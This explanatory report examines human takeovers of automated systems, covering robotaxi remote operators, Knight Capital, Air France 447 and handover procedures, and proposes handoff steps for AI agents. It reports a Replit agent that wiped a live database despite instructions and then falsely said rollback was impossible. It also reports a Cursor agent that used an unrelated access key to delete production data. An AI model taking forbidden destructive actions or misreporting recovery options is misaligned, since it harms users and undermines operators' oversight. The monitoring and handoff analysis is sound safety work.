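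None of these reports describes what the remote driver could see. The word "hidden" suggests that the stump wasn't visible on the operator's screen, and judging a gap of a few centimetres through cameras is hard. Delay on the connection may also have contributed. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that Tesla gave no figure for its own delay. In that time, a car travels about 1.2 metres at 9 mph, which could matter next to a barricade, but only 5 centimetres at 0.4 mph, so delay is a poor explanation for the Dallas crash.

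Without the takeovers, the cars would probably have stayed where they were until they found a way forward or someone came to move them. Waiting would have taken time and might have blocked a street, but a stationary car would not have hit a fence. Under the success-rate formula, these interventions made no difference because the run would have failed either way. The formula reflects the harm only if it includes the severity of each failure, since a crash is worse than getting stuck.

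### Five crashes without a crash rate

Lambert writes that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. This is bound to be true, because a takeover without a collision produces no crash report. Five crashes in 100 takeovers would be alarming, but five in 100,000 might be a very good record. Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to answer.

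*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 43 crashes of Tesla's taxis up to September 2026, still with only five, or 12 percent, under remote drivers. Remote drivers surely cover much less than 12 percent of the distance, since they drive slowly and mostly to free a stuck car, so they probably crash more often per mile than the software does. But they take over only where the software has failed, such as at a gap beside a concrete mixer. The comparison therefore can't show that they drive worse than the software would have in the same places.

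The count may be too low. In two of the five reports, Tesla did not list a remote operator in the driver-type field, and the person's role appears only in the written narrative. Tesla kept those narratives confidential until May 2026. Motorhead points out that Tesla listed its automated system as engaged in all five crashes, so anyone reading only the coded fields would have blamed the software for at least two crashes that happened under human control.

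Waymo, Tesla's main competitor, gives its remote staff less control. They answer questions and suggest what to do, while the car's software drives. According to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*, Waymo has a tool for moving a stuck car out of a traffic lane at 2 mph with the steering at fixed angles, but told Senator Markey in February 2026 that nobody had used it outside training. Motorhead found no crash with a remote driver in control among more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another taxi company. Waymo's arrangement rules out crashes like Tesla's, in which a remote operator was driving, but its staff can still give wrong answers.

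### The wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

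The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus illegally. Nobody was hurt.

This is the clearest disruption among the driving cases, because the car was already doing the right thing when the answer arrived. If the assistant had answered correctly, or had taken longer, the car would probably have stayed where it was until the bus moved on. If the car had been unable to ask, it might have passed the bus anyway. The Austin school district had reported other Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update the month before.

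The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Both explanations look weak, because Waymo's assistants without US licences work overseas and this one was in Michigan, and because Waymo reports an average delay of 150 milliseconds for its US staff. The assistant may have had a poor view, misread the scene, or taken other cars driving past as a sign that the bus wasn't loading.

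All seven companies assured the senator's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but in this case the car followed it. A car that requests help because its own reading is uncertain has little basis for rejecting the reply. Its software can more easily reject an instruction to drive into a wall, which its sensors can detect, than a wrong answer about what a flashing light means.

### When every car asks at once

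On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that going ahead is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Their requests came in faster than the assistants could answer. Some cars waited for a reply in already congested streets, which made the congestion worse.

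Such a queue can grow quickly. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 140 a minute. They keep up at 130 requests a minute, but at 200 the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait more than four minutes for an answer. This can happen even if each assistant answers as quickly and accurately as usual.

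The waiting held up emergency services. At a city hearing reported by the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), officials described at least three Waymo cars that between them delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the electricity company that had started the trouble. Waymo apologised and cited the surge in requests, which had also slowed its hotline for emergency crews.

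Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Each car did roughly what Waymo had designed it to do, but that design includes the rule for when to request confirmation. Requesting it at a dark signal is sensible when one signal fails. In a citywide power cut, the cars all need confirmation at the same time, and each extra request delays the answers to the others.

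Answering the requests in order may not have cleared the jam either. A post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled cars were blocking one another, so an assistant might have to move a particular car first. The assistant can't see which one if the system treats each car as a separate case.

The cars could already treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, so most would probably have crossed safely without asking remote staff. Waymo seems to have reached the same conclusion. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo updates its fleet of driverless robotaxis to prevent future power outage* (2025) reports that within days the company began updating its software so that cars recognise a large power cut and act more decisively, without overwhelming remote staff. Fewer questions also mean fewer chances for a person to catch a mistake, and Waymo has published nothing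 that shows how often a confirmation changed what a car did.

### Knight Capital and the wrong rollback

Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, used a program called an order router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. On 1 August 2012, the router made trades over about 45 minutes that cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the events in an October 2013 order against the firm.

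All eight of the router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the program, so if anyone switched Power Peg back on, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was complete.

In July 2012, Knight installed code for a new trading scheme. It replaced an old function called Power Peg and reused its flag, a marker on incoming orders that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When the market opened, those seven servers handled flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders without stopping.

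Knight's staff could see that the firm was trading enormous volumes but did not know why. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff who received them did not act on them.

The engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers went back to the old code, and because flagged orders were still coming in, Power Peg started running on all eight servers instead of one.

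The engineers rolled back the new code because the trouble had begun the day it went live, and undoing the latest change is an ordinary response and often the quickest repair. The rollback failed because it restored only the software. Incoming orders still carried a flag that had a different meaning in the old code, so the old version was no longer safe to run. This limit of rollback would have been hard to see without knowing that the servers differed.

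If the engineers had not removed the new code from the seven servers, Knight would still have lost money through the eighth, but more slowly. It is unclear how much of the loss came after the removal. Disconnecting the router from the market would have stopped the faulty orders whatever their cause, but it would also have halted customers' genuine orders. The regulator criticised Knight for having no adequate written procedure for such an incident, which left the technology team to work out the problem during live trading.

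### Air France 447

Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on the night of 1 June 2009, with 228 people on board. The captain went to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. A few minutes later, ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot switched itself off. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012.

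The aircraft was flying level at 35,000 feet, and nothing else was wrong with it. The computers had detected that the speed readings disagreed, but the cockpit displays did not show this clearly. The crew got an alarm that the autopilot had disconnected, then a series of other messages, and had to work out the reason themselves.

The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. The correct response to a stall is to lower the nose, but the co-pilot mostly kept pulling it up. The aircraft fell into the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had switched off, killing everyone on board.

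A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the crew never mentioned it. When the measured speed later fell very low, the computers rejected the readings as invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still just as deeply stalled. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned, so the correct action may have seemed to the crew to cause the alarm. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection and had to make sense of the situation from scratch. In terms of situation awareness, the crew had many of the facts but did not understand what they meant together.

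The autopilot had already disconnected, so the useful comparison is with a crew that did very little, rather than with automation left in charge. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to hold a set nose angle and engine power, and the blocked probes recovered within about a minute. The BEA studied 13 other flights on which similar aircraft had lost their speed readings at cruising height. In most of them, the altitude changed by no more than about 1,000 feet, and all ended safely, so the sudden handoff did not make the crash inevitable. However, the BEA found that neither co-pilot had been trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings, which is the lack of practice Bainbridge had warned about 26 years earlier.

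### Recovering a database without the agent's help

In two more recent cases, the person arrived after the damage and repaired it. Both involve coding agents that deleted a company's live database.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a programming platform. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission, but it ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent replied that a rollback was impossible in this case. He tried one anyway, and it restored the data.

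Lemkin's only information about whether the records could be recovered was the agent's incorrect statement that they could not be. If he had believed it, he would have had to rebuild them by hand or lose them. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the platform would separate test databases from live ones.

This false report of failure could have done as much harm as a false report of success, though false reports of success get more attention. If an agent has never checked the hosting platform for saved copies, its trace contains no evidence of whether they exist, but it may write about them as fluently as if it had checked.

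The second deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to its founder, Jer Crane, a coding agent in the Cursor editor was working on a test version of the system when it ran into a problem with login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used the key to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's hosting provider. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so the deletion, which took nine seconds, erased them too.

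Nobody could have stepped in during those nine seconds. When Crane later asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the test version. This helped somewhat in understanding the mistake but not in recovering the data. Crane's team restored the newest separate backup, which was three months old, and began to rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data from its own copies.

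Without this human work, PocketOS would have had no database, and its customers would have had no record of who had booked which car. But the outcome depended much more on which copies of the data existed and where they were kept than on how well anyone understood the agent. In both cases, the reliable information came from the system that stored the data. Lemkin got it by pressing the rollback button, and Crane got it by asking the provider.

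### Four causes

In the other cases, the intervention itself went wrong or came too late. The causes overlap.

| Case | Wrong picture of the state | Action that spread the fault | Too little time | Too many requests at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's remote drivers | Probably | No | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| School bus in Austin | Yes | No | Not known | Not known |
| Power cut in San Francisco | No sign of it | Partly, as stalled cars blocked others | No | Yes |
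| Knight Capital | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Air France 447 | Yes | Yes, the climb led to the stall | Yes | No |

The most common cause is that the operator misunderstands the state of the system, but hindsight makes this seem more common than it is. Investigators know the outcome, and can nearly always find some fact that would have changed the operator's mind. At Knight Capital, for example, the 97 emails look like an obvious warning only to someone who knows what Power Peg was.

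Time is also harder to separate from the other factors than it appears in the table, because how much time a person needs depends on whether there is a safe action that works before anyone knows the cause. Knight's engineers had 45 minutes, which was too little to find a missing file on one server in eight but enough to disconnect the router. The Air France crew had too little time to diagnose a stall they didn't recognise, but enough to set the nose angle and engine power given in the procedure.

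In most of these cases, the cars could have waited. Tesla's cars could have stayed where they were while someone looked more closely, and the Waymo car was already stopped in front of the bus. In San Francisco, however, the stopped cars were the problem. Stopping whenever in doubt works for a single car on a quiet street, but hundreds of stopped cars can block streets that ambulances need.

Some events can't yet be placed in the table. In June 2026, a driver in Katy, Texas, was using Tesla's driver-assistance system when the car left the road and hit a house, killing a person inside. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) states that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to the floor, and that the car was going faster than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit. Investigators have not determined why the driver pressed the accelerator. The driver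 may have been mistakenly trying to correct the car, may have hit the wrong pedal, or may have pressed it for a reason unrelated to the automation.

### Why rescues rarely become case reports

These cases can't show that people usually make things worse by stepping in, because each became public through a report or investigation of a possible failure. Tesla has to report a remote takeover only if there is a crash. The NTSB investigates accidents and dangerous violations, and the Securities and Exchange Commission acts when it suspects that a firm has broken its rules. There is no form for recording that a remote driver safely backed a car out of a dead end.

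Suppose remote drivers take over 10,000 times and crash 5 times. The public record would contain only those 5 takeovers, because it includes only the ones that end in a crash. If the drivers crashed much less often, the record would contain fewer reports, but it would still leave out the successful takeovers.

Successful interventions are sometimes recorded because a related failure drew attention. When a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote assistant called the emergency number and later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police. The NTSB mentions this because it was investigating the collision. The 13 flights that lost their speed readings and landed safely were studied closely mainly because a fourteenth crashed. Lemkin's and Crane's recoveries became known because the deletions had already made news.

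A successful early intervention is also hard to recognise, even for the person who made it. If Knight's staff had read the emails at eight o'clock and taken the eighth server offline, they would have had a normal trading day. They might have noted a missing file, but nobody could have known that they had prevented a $460 million loss. Someone who stops an agent just before a deletion would also find it hard to tell how much damage they had prevented.

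Companies could supply much of the missing data without waiting for accidents. Waymo and Tesla must already know how often their staff step in, since each request passes through their systems. If Tesla logged every takeover, with its reason and result, researchers could calculate a crash rate instead of only counting the five crashes. To judge whether takeovers were worthwhile, they would also need to know what happened to similar stuck cars that nobody took over.

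## Handover procedures in driving, aviation and hospitals

Knight's engineers had no adequate procedure for their emergency. Some other fields have written procedures because people in them so often take over from a machine or from each other. A UN regulation sets out how a self-driving car returns control to its driver, pilots exchange control with three fixed sentences, and many hospital doctors use five headings to hand over their patients. The evidence for these procedures ranges from a study of more than 10,000 hospital admissions to little more than long experience.

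### How a car returns control to its driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate for long periods without the driver's help. They operate on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The original version took effect in January 2021 and limited the speed to 60 km/h. The January 2023 version, described here, allows up to 130 km/h, but cars may exceed 60 km/h only if they can change lanes by themselves to make an emergency stop. A United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation.

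Before a takeover is needed, the system must make sure that someone could take over. A driver can switch it on only while sitting in the driver's seat with the belt fastened. From then on, it must find at least two separate signs from the last 30 seconds that the driver is available, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or a touch on the controls. If it doesn't, it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it must ask the driver to take over.

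The regulation calls this request a transition demand. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For an unexpected one, such as roadworks, bad weather or a system fault, the demand must come as soon as the system detects the problem.

The car keeps driving while it waits for the driver to take over. It gives a visual signal and a sound or vibration, and turns off any film or email on its own screens. Within four seconds the warning must become stronger and, in a moving car, include vibration. The driver normally has at least ten seconds from the start of the demand before the car begins to stop by itself.

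A driver can take over from the automated driving system by holding the wheel and steering, braking or accelerating firmly enough to override it. Otherwise, the driver must take hold of the wheel and the system must confirm that they are attentive, meaning that they are looking mainly at the road or in the mirrors, or that their head movements are directed mainly at the driving task.

If the driver doesn't respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on the hazard lights, slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. If the car keeps its speed at 130 km/h while it waits ten seconds for the driver, it covers about 360 metres and then needs another 160 to stop at that rate, about half a kilometre in total. It then stays there until someone drives it away, and someone must restart the engine before switching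 the system back on. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

Pressing the brake or accelerator more than slightly triggers a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over fully. When the system switches off, it must not change to a simpler mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, presumably because the driver could mistake this for the full system. If a collision is imminent, the system may delay switching off and may reduce the effect of the driver's inputs or ignore them.

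The regulation is a standard for approving cars, and drivers may still take over badly in a car that meets it. The attention check should catch a driver who grabs the wheel while still reading an email, but the simulator experiments suggest that a driver can be ready to steer before understanding what is happening on the road.

### The new driving rules of 2026

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are not yet in force and can't take effect before the end of January 2027. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will become binding on those that accept it. A parallel version for countries such as the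 United States and China has no force in each country until that country writes it into its own law.

The new rules contain fewer fixed tests. A manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview, notes that this includes managing the change between automated and manual control. Manufacturers must also monitor their cars on the road and report serious events. This could eventually provide evidence about real takeovers, which simulators can't provide.

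GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists several proposals for the guidance that will accompany the rules. One would have the car continuously display enough information for a person to take over, for example through ambient lighting or a change of colour on the dashboard. A coloured light may alert a driver to get ready, but it conveys little about what is wrong. The drafting group has postponed work on remote assistance, so the rules do not yet address the kind of help that led a Waymo car to pass the school bus in Austin.

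The amendments to Regulation No. 157 due for a vote in March 2027 are mostly administrative. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes them as covering manufacturers' safety management and differences between countries' traffic rules.

### Who has the controls

Many aircraft have two sets of controls, so two pilots can each believe that the other is flying, or both try to fly at once. According to the magazine Flying, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says such misunderstandings have caused accidents. The FAA recommends a short spoken exchange to prevent them. An instructor who wants a student to fly says, "You have the flight controls." The student answers, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first sentence.

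Each sentence in the exchange gives one of the pilots information they need. When the student answers, the instructor knows that the student has accepted control and that it is safe to let go. An instructor who let go after the first sentence might leave nobody flying if the student hadn't heard it. When the instructor repeats that sentence, the student knows that the instructor heard the answer and is no longer flying. Without the repetition, the student might be working against the instructor on the controls at a critical moment, a danger that the FAA also mentions, according to Aviation Safety.

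Words alone can't remove all doubt about a handover, because whoever speaks last never learns whether the other person heard. The procedure in *Positive Transfer of Controls* (2008) therefore includes a visual check that the other pilot has the controls.

*Assuming Control of the Aircraft*, from a US Navy flight manual, requires pilots to use the word "controls" when one hands over to the other, and forbids "it", which could refer to almost anything. Either pilot may begin the exchange. Navy pilots use this exchange in every type of aircraft because they will fly with many people they don't know.

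There is little direct evidence of how many accidents the exchange prevents. In *You have the flight controls*, an article from the US pilots' association AOPA, the writer suspects that clumsy transfers cause many losses of control, but notes that a lot of them do too little damage to enter the national accident database. Those records therefore can't be used to calculate accident rates with and without the exchange. It is reasonable to use the exchange because it closes two obvious gaps and takes a few seconds, but there is no effect size that a designer of agents could use.

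The exchange establishes only who is flying. A student who has said all the words correctly may not know that one fuel tank is nearly empty. The Navy manual has a separate spoken report for the engine instruments, fuel and position. The crew of Air France 447 knew that the autopilot had disconnected and that they had to fly, but they didn't understand what the aircraft was doing.

### Five headings for a patient

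When a hospital doctor goes off shift, by contrast, it is usually clear who will be responsible for the patients overnight, but that person may know nothing about them. I-PASS is a method for passing on what they need to know, and its letters stand for its five parts.

The outgoing doctor starts with illness severity, so that the incoming doctor knows which patients to worry about. The patient summary then gives the reason for admission, what has happened since and the current plan. The action list states what remains to be done, or that there is nothing to do. Situation awareness and contingency plans cover what might go wrong and how to respond. In the last part, synthesis by receiver, the incoming doctor briefly repeats the main points so that the outgoing doctor can correct any mistakes.

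In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, Starmer and colleagues (2014) tested the program on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the program, then counted again during the same six months of the following year. The hospitals started at three different times between 2011 and 2013. Nurses searched patients' records and collected reports from staff, and two doctors judged each suspected error without knowing when it had happened.

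| | Before, per 100 admissions | After, per 100 admissions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Injuries caused by errors | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Errors that caused no injury | 19.7 | 15.5 | −21% |
| Injuries from treatment without an error | 3.0 | 2.8 | No clear change |

The study covered 10,740 admissions. Spoken handoffs took 2.4 minutes per patient before the change and 2.5 minutes after it, so the extra content added almost no time. Diagnostic errors fell by more than a third, but medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, hardly changed.

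Errors fell significantly at six of the nine hospitals. At the hospital with the most admissions, the error rate rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, although that could be chance. Written and spoken handoffs had improved at all nine, so a better handoff wasn't always enough to reduce errors. One hospital's rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8, and without that hospital the overall reduction would be about 17 percent instead of 23.

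### What a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out

All nine hospitals adopted the programme, so none served as a control. Errors might have fallen anyway because of new software, different staff or a general effort to make hospitals safer. For example, new limits on the working hours of US doctors in training took effect in July 2011, soon after the first hospitals began collecting data. Because the hospitals started the programme at different times, a single event is unlikely to explain the whole reduction, but several smaller changes could have contributed.

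Chance could also have exaggerated the improvement. Error rates fell most at the two hospitals where they started highest, as one would expect if those hospitals' first six months had been unusually bad.

People may also have changed how they recorded errors. The nurses who collected the data knew whether the programme had started, and some reports came from doctors in training who had just been through a campaign about handoffs. The rate of injuries that involved no error stayed steady, which is some evidence that the nurses were searching as thoroughly as before, but it wouldn't reveal a change in what people regarded as an error. Recorded errors in taking a patient's history or examining them fell from 43 to zero, a drop so complete that a change in reporting or classification may partly explain it.

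Starmer and colleagues say that their design can't prove that the programme caused the reduction, but they think it is the most likely explanation. That seems fair, given the size of the fall and the improvement in the handoffs themselves. It is much less certain which parts of the programme were responsible. Besides the five headings, it included a two-hour workshop, an hour of role play, a computer course, feedback from senior doctors who watched handoffs, and a publicity campaign with posters. A company that gives its agents a template with the same five headings would be copying only the easiest part to copy, and nobody knows how much of the benefit came from that part.

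Later studies give clearer evidence that the I-PASS method changes handoffs than that it protects patients. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 electronic handoffs. Eight of the nine elements they measured were still better after 18 months, but they found no significant change in outcomes such as readmissions and urinary infections. Many other factors affect those outcomes, so the result doesn't contradict the earlier study. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites other research that found lasting improvements in safety and communication across a range of settings.

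In *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, an audit at a Sudanese teaching hospital, brief daily reminders and open support from senior doctors seemed to help staff keep using the method despite a heavy workload. Like the larger study, the audit made only a before-and-after comparison, so it has the same weaknesses.

### What the procedures have in common

The three procedures developed separately, but they perform several of the same functions.

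| Function | Car to driver | Pilot to pilot | Doctor to doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear trigger | Transition demand | The first fixed sentence | End of a shift |
| Safe fallback | The car stops itself | The first pilot keeps flying until the other answers | The first doctor is still there to ask, and leaves contingency plans |
| One party in charge | The system drives until it switches off | The exchange settles it | Responsibility passes with the patient |
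| Compact account of the state | Warning signals only | None, unless the pilots add a briefing | The first four headings |
| Acknowledgement | Control input, or hands on the wheel and attention | Spoken answer, repetition and a look | Read-back of the main points |

Handover procedures in driving, aviation and hospitals differ most in how much they convey about the current situation. A driver with ten seconds to take over has no time to read an explanation, but can see most of what matters through the windscreen. A doctor has two and a half minutes per patient, and can't tell by looking at the patient which test result is overdue. Anyone designing a handover therefore has to ask how much time the receiver will have and what they can find out for themselves.

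The acknowledgements also test different things. A driver's hands on the wheel and eyes on the road show that they are able to act, while a pilot's answer shows that they accept responsibility. Only the doctor's read-back tests whether the receiver has understood the situation, and even then they can repeat a list without seeing what it implies. An operator who clicks "take over" on an agent shows at most that they accept responsibility, as the pilot does.

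No one has shown that any of these procedures works because of one particular function. The hospital study, which has the best data, tested all the functions together. The functions are best treated as a checklist of gaps that experienced people have found worth closing.

### Where AI agents differ

A car can usually stop at the side of the road and be fairly safe. Some agents can also stop safely, such as a coding agent that works on a separate copy of the files and can pause for a week without harm. But if the agent in the record migration stops after 6,000 records, some customers are in both databases and the rest are only in the old one. If staff keep editing records in the meantime, the two databases end up with conflicting information. Somebody has to design a safe stopping point for this agent, for example by keeping the old database in use until the copy is complete. The rule for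 planned events in Regulation No. 157 would help here. An agent that will need a person's approval before the final switch could ask for it while it can still stop at a safe point.

Agents can also act faster than a person can read. Regulation No. 157 requires the car to keep driving during the transition demand, because a sudden stop on a motorway is usually more dangerous than ten more seconds of driving. But an agent that kept working while it waited for the operator could finish the action the operator was supposed to prevent. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database needed only nine seconds. Ten seconds would also be too short for an operator to learn the state of the work, since even a one-page note takes a couple of minutes to read. An agent would therefore often need to hold back any irreversible action until the operator has answered.

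Pilots and doctors also have the advantage of taking over from someone with similar training. An incoming doctor knows what a colleague would normally have checked and can notice when a check is missing. An operator taking over from an agent can't count on this because, as Hochstein warned, the agent may not behave like a human colleague.

The most serious difference is that an agent may misreport its own state. These procedures mainly check whether the receiver is ready or has understood, and do much less to check whether the sender is right. If a doctor passes on a wrong diagnosis and the incoming doctor repeats it accurately, the read-back succeeds even though the diagnosis is wrong. The incoming doctor can at least examine the patient and look at lab results, and an operator taking over from an agent needs a similar independent check. Replit's agent, for example, told Lemkin something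 false about the rollback, and reading it back would not have exposed the error.

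## Handoff protocols for AI agents, step by step

The steps below adapt the handoff procedures used in cars, cockpits and hospitals to AI agents, drawing on the results of the takeover experiments and the advice in current technical documentation. The sequence is a proposal, and some steps have much better support than others.

| Step | Failure it prevents | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trigger | Help comes too late or for the wrong run | Mixed: accurate warnings often made agents worse, and the evidence against late calls isn't causal |
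| 2. Pause at a safe point | The agent does damage while the operator reads, or stops halfway through a change | Case reports and reasoning |
| 3. Handoff note | The operator repeats work or breaks a limit | Good when language models take over, untested with people |
| 4. Acknowledgement | Both parties act, neither acts, or the operator misreads the note | Long use in aviation; in hospitals, only as part of a larger programme |
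| 5. Transfer of authority | The agent keeps changing what the operator is repairing | Reasoning |
| 6. Human action | The original problem remains | Good when the person has a fact that the agent lacks, weak otherwise |
| 7. Check of the outside systems | Everyone relies on a false or outdated report | Case reports, and benchmarks of repeated writes |
| 8. Handback | The agent continues with an outdated plan | Experiments show the danger but don't test the remedy |
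| 9. Separate record | Nobody can tell whose step caused a later fault | Case reports |

The order of the steps can change. An operator should check the outside systems both before and after acting on them. If an agent is doing damage, the operator should cut off its access first and ask for the note later.

### What should start a handoff

A fixed rule makes the agent wait for a person before certain actions, however confident the agent is. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, from Partnership on AI, a non-profit of AI companies and outside researchers, lists three factors for choosing those actions: how much harm a failure could do, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much freedom the agent's tools and memory give it. Its examples of irreversible actions include moving money, deleting data and sending messages. Such a rule could have prevented the deletion at PocketOS.

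Chen and colleagues point out that the action a model selects is not the same as the permission the system then uses. A click on a button marked "OK" can confirm a deletion, and one shell command can bundle many operations, so a filter that searches for the word "delete" could miss both. It is safer to attach the rule to the permission, for example by giving the agent a database account that can't delete anything. Even then, a fixed rule won't catch an error made up of permitted actions, such as adding the same customer twice.

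An agent can also ask for help when it is unsure. Amazon Web Services' guidance for companies that build agents, *AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*, recommends calling a person when confidence falls below a threshold, when the stakes are high, or when the agent has used up its allowed retries. A program can count retries reliably, but confidence is a weaker signal because an agent that is confidently wrong won't ask for help.

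Agents also overlook or ignore good reasons for doubt. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 runs, the trace contained evidence against the agents' mistaken belief before the failure became visible, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 runs, an agent mentioned the evidence but didn't change course. One agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A language model labelled these runs, and the study reports no human check of its labels, so the counts may be off.

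Outside monitors don't depend on the agent to doubt its own work. Partnership on AI proposes real-time failure detection, in which automated systems follow an agent's behavior, flag anything unusual, and either stop the run or call a person. In Wang and colleagues' study, the labelling model classified 74 percent of the failures as ones an independent checker could have caught by reading evidence the agents had left unused. This figure is an estimate from finished traces, and nobody reran the agents with such a checker to test it.

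In 29 of the 95 runs, something flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, an agent noticed that it was stuck in a loop and made a new plan, but kept the false belief that had caused the loop. Wang and colleagues use an invented example to show why repair matters. Each step has a 3 percent chance of introducing an error, and an error has a 5 percent chance per step of ruining the run. Without repair, about 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps. If each step also has a 25 percent chance of repairing an existing error, about 60 percent survive.

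A monitor also helps little if it relies on the same evidence as the agent. Wang and colleagues cite a study of programs that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the programs involved a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9 percent of correct payments, while the best rule that counted the programs' votes blocked 7.4 percent.

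Warnings from critics led some agents to abandon correct answers. A monitor that pauses the run for an operator to review can avoid part of this harm. If the operator finds nothing wrong, the harness can resume without adding anything to the agent's working context, so the false alarm delays the run but doesn't prompt the agent to change its work.

The operator's judgement is still necessary, because only the operator may know that the user has changed their mind or that the invoices go out tonight. But it is a poor substitute for the other triggers. In the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the fault typically entered about a fifth of the way through and became visible only after another two thirds of the run, so an operator who waits for a visible symptom will usually intervene near the end.

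Each trigger adds requests, and Partnership on AI warns that badly calibrated monitoring can overwhelm operators or miss critical failures. If a request takes four minutes to handle properly, an operator can handle 15 an hour. If each agent sends three an hour, one operator can serve at most five agents and has no time for anything else. Irreversible, high-stakes actions should therefore get the operator's attention first.

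How well an agent chooses when to ask for human help can matter more than its overall accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 percent, one needed people to review 39.2 percent of its work and the other 29.6 percent. AWS recommends measuring each trigger separately so that a company can identify which one sends its staff too many requests. It also advises keeping requests for human help separate from routine task transfers between agents.

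### Pausing, repeating and undoing

A safe point is a moment when no action is in progress and outside systems would remain usable if nobody came back for hours. In the record migration, this is the gap between two batches, as long as the company still uses the old database. When a handoff begins, the harness should hold back new actions, let any harmless action already in progress finish, and list any action whose outcome is unknown.

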